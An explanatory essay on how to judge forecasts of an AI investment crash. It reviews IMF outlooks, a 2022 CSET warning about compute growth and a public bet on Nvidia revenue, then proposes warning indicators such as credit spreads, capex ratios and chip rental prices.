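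Weak profits are ambiguous evidence about whether AI is raising productivity. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* points out that competition could lower the profits investors expect from AI, and so reduce investment, even if the productivity gains arrive. In a price war, laboratories could miss their revenue targets because AI had become cheap, which would hurt their shareholders but benefit nearly everyone else.

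A continued AI boom can itself make credit more expensive, because it adds to demand and inflation, which can raise interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, towards the end of the dot-com boom (IMF, 2025). If AI investment pushes rates up, a credit squeeze may result from strong demand for AI and should make a forecaster slightly more optimistic about the technology.

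The autumn of 2026 contained both kinds of shock. Borrowing costs and opposition to data centres explain much of the fall in share prices up to November, and neither is evidence that AI works less well. OpenAI's missed revenue target in December looks more like evidence about products. But customers may have moved to a competitor such as Anthropic, whose share price was rising at the time. The combined revenue of all the large laboratories would be better evidence than OpenAI's alone.

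### Checking old predictions

A forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. In October 2025 the IMF expected the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, and a year later its estimate was still 3.1%. In between, a war had raised the expected average oil price by almost 41%, and AI investment had offset the damage. Anyone who checked only the growth figure would miss both surprises and overestimate how well the IMF had understood 2026.

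Probabilities are even harder to check, because one outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right. World growth is not expected to fall below 2% in 2026, but the 25% probability given to that could still have been right. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance to each of twenty separate events, about five of them should happen. There have not been twenty separate AI crashes, so forecasts of them can't yet be checked this way.

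In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in *AI and Compute* that growth in training compute would soon have to slow. Between 2012 and 2018, compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They calculated that at this rate, a single training run would cost more than the annual output of the US by 2026. They also expected problems with chip supply and with engineering such large systems.

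The warning that the trend could not last was correct. Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 suggests that the faster trend had ended before the warning appeared. Even at the slower rate, compute grows 625-fold in four years, compared with about 18,000-fold at the old rate. A reader who took "slowdown" to mean that compute would level off would have been badly wrong about the following years.

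The word "slowdown" was too vague to test, because it fits both fivefold growth and no growth. A testable forecast would have given a growth rate and a period, such as "less than threefold growth a year between 2022 and 2025". The cost argument also needed a forecast of how much companies would be willing to spend. The four largest spenders have since almost tripled their capital spending in two years.

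A public bet on whether AI would crash by the end of 2026 set precise thresholds, which the CSET warning did not. One was $8.5 billion of quarterly data-centre revenue at Nvidia. That revenue averaged $11.9 billion a quarter in the financial year to January 2024, so reaching the threshold would have meant a 28% fall. By mid-2026, quarterly revenue was more than ten times the threshold and would have had to fall by over 90% to reach it.

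Very few crashes are that large. Telecoms capital spending fell by about half after 2000, and everyone calls that a bust. In the illustrative industry, orders for chips would fall by 78% if the compute stock stopped growing altogether, which would have left Nvidia with more than twice the threshold. (If chips lasted six years, so that owners replaced only a few each year, the fall would be 96% and would count as a crash.)

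The deadline was also too early. A bet that ends within three months of the peak in Nvidia's share price can't show whether investment will fall too, because in the telecoms bust investment took more than a year to follow share prices down.

### Better warning signs

A warning threshold should scale with the baseline. Nvidia's revenue has been doubling every year, so two quarters without growth would leave it 29% below that trend, and four quarters would leave it 50% below. This makes "no growth for two quarters" a meaningful warning whether revenue is $10 billion or $100 billion. Two quarters is also long enough to rule out some of the brief lulls when buyers wait for a new generation of chips.

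The thresholds below follow the same principle. They are suggestions, and nobody has tested them on past data.

| Indicator | Warning threshold | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra interest that large cloud companies pay compared with governments | Half a point higher for a full quarter | Lenders are losing confidence |
| Capex-to-cash-flow ratio | Above 1 while sales of bonds and shares are falling | Companies will soon have to cut capex |
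| Capex plans of the four largest spenders | No higher than the year before | Investment is far below most baselines |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | No growth for two quarters | Chip orders are six months behind trend |
| Rent for a given type of chip | Down by much more than 23% in a year | Demand is weak |
| Combined revenue of the large laboratories | Growth rate halves for two quarters | Products are disappointing or prices are falling |

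Chip rental prices help identify the cause of a shock. They normally fall 23% a year as new chips improve. If chip orders and rental prices both fall faster than expected, customers probably want less computing. If orders fall while rental prices hold steady or rise, customers still want computing, but money or supply is short.

The size of a company's debts shows how much a shock would hurt it, but not how likely a shock is. The large cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, those rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from under 1% to 10% in two years, according to ANI's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026). A rising share shows that lenders are still willing to lend, but it also means AI companies would have more borrowing to replace if lenders changed their minds.

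By late November 2026, the largest cloud companies' borrowing costs had risen by half a percentage point. The IMF's 2025 scenario assumed a rise of the same size, but for all companies in rich countries and lasting two years. The four largest spenders had not cut their plans in response, so the first sign of a funding shock had appeared without the fall in investment through which it would affect compute.

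Even a good indicator gives many false alarms when crashes are rare. Suppose a crash begins in 15% of years, and an indicator gives a warning in 80% of those years and 20% of the others. A crash would follow only 41% of its warnings. If a second indicator were equally good and fully independent of the first, a crash would follow 74% of their joint warnings. Share prices and borrowing costs usually worsen together, so a second warning from one of them adds much less information than that. A fall in chip orders some months later would add more.
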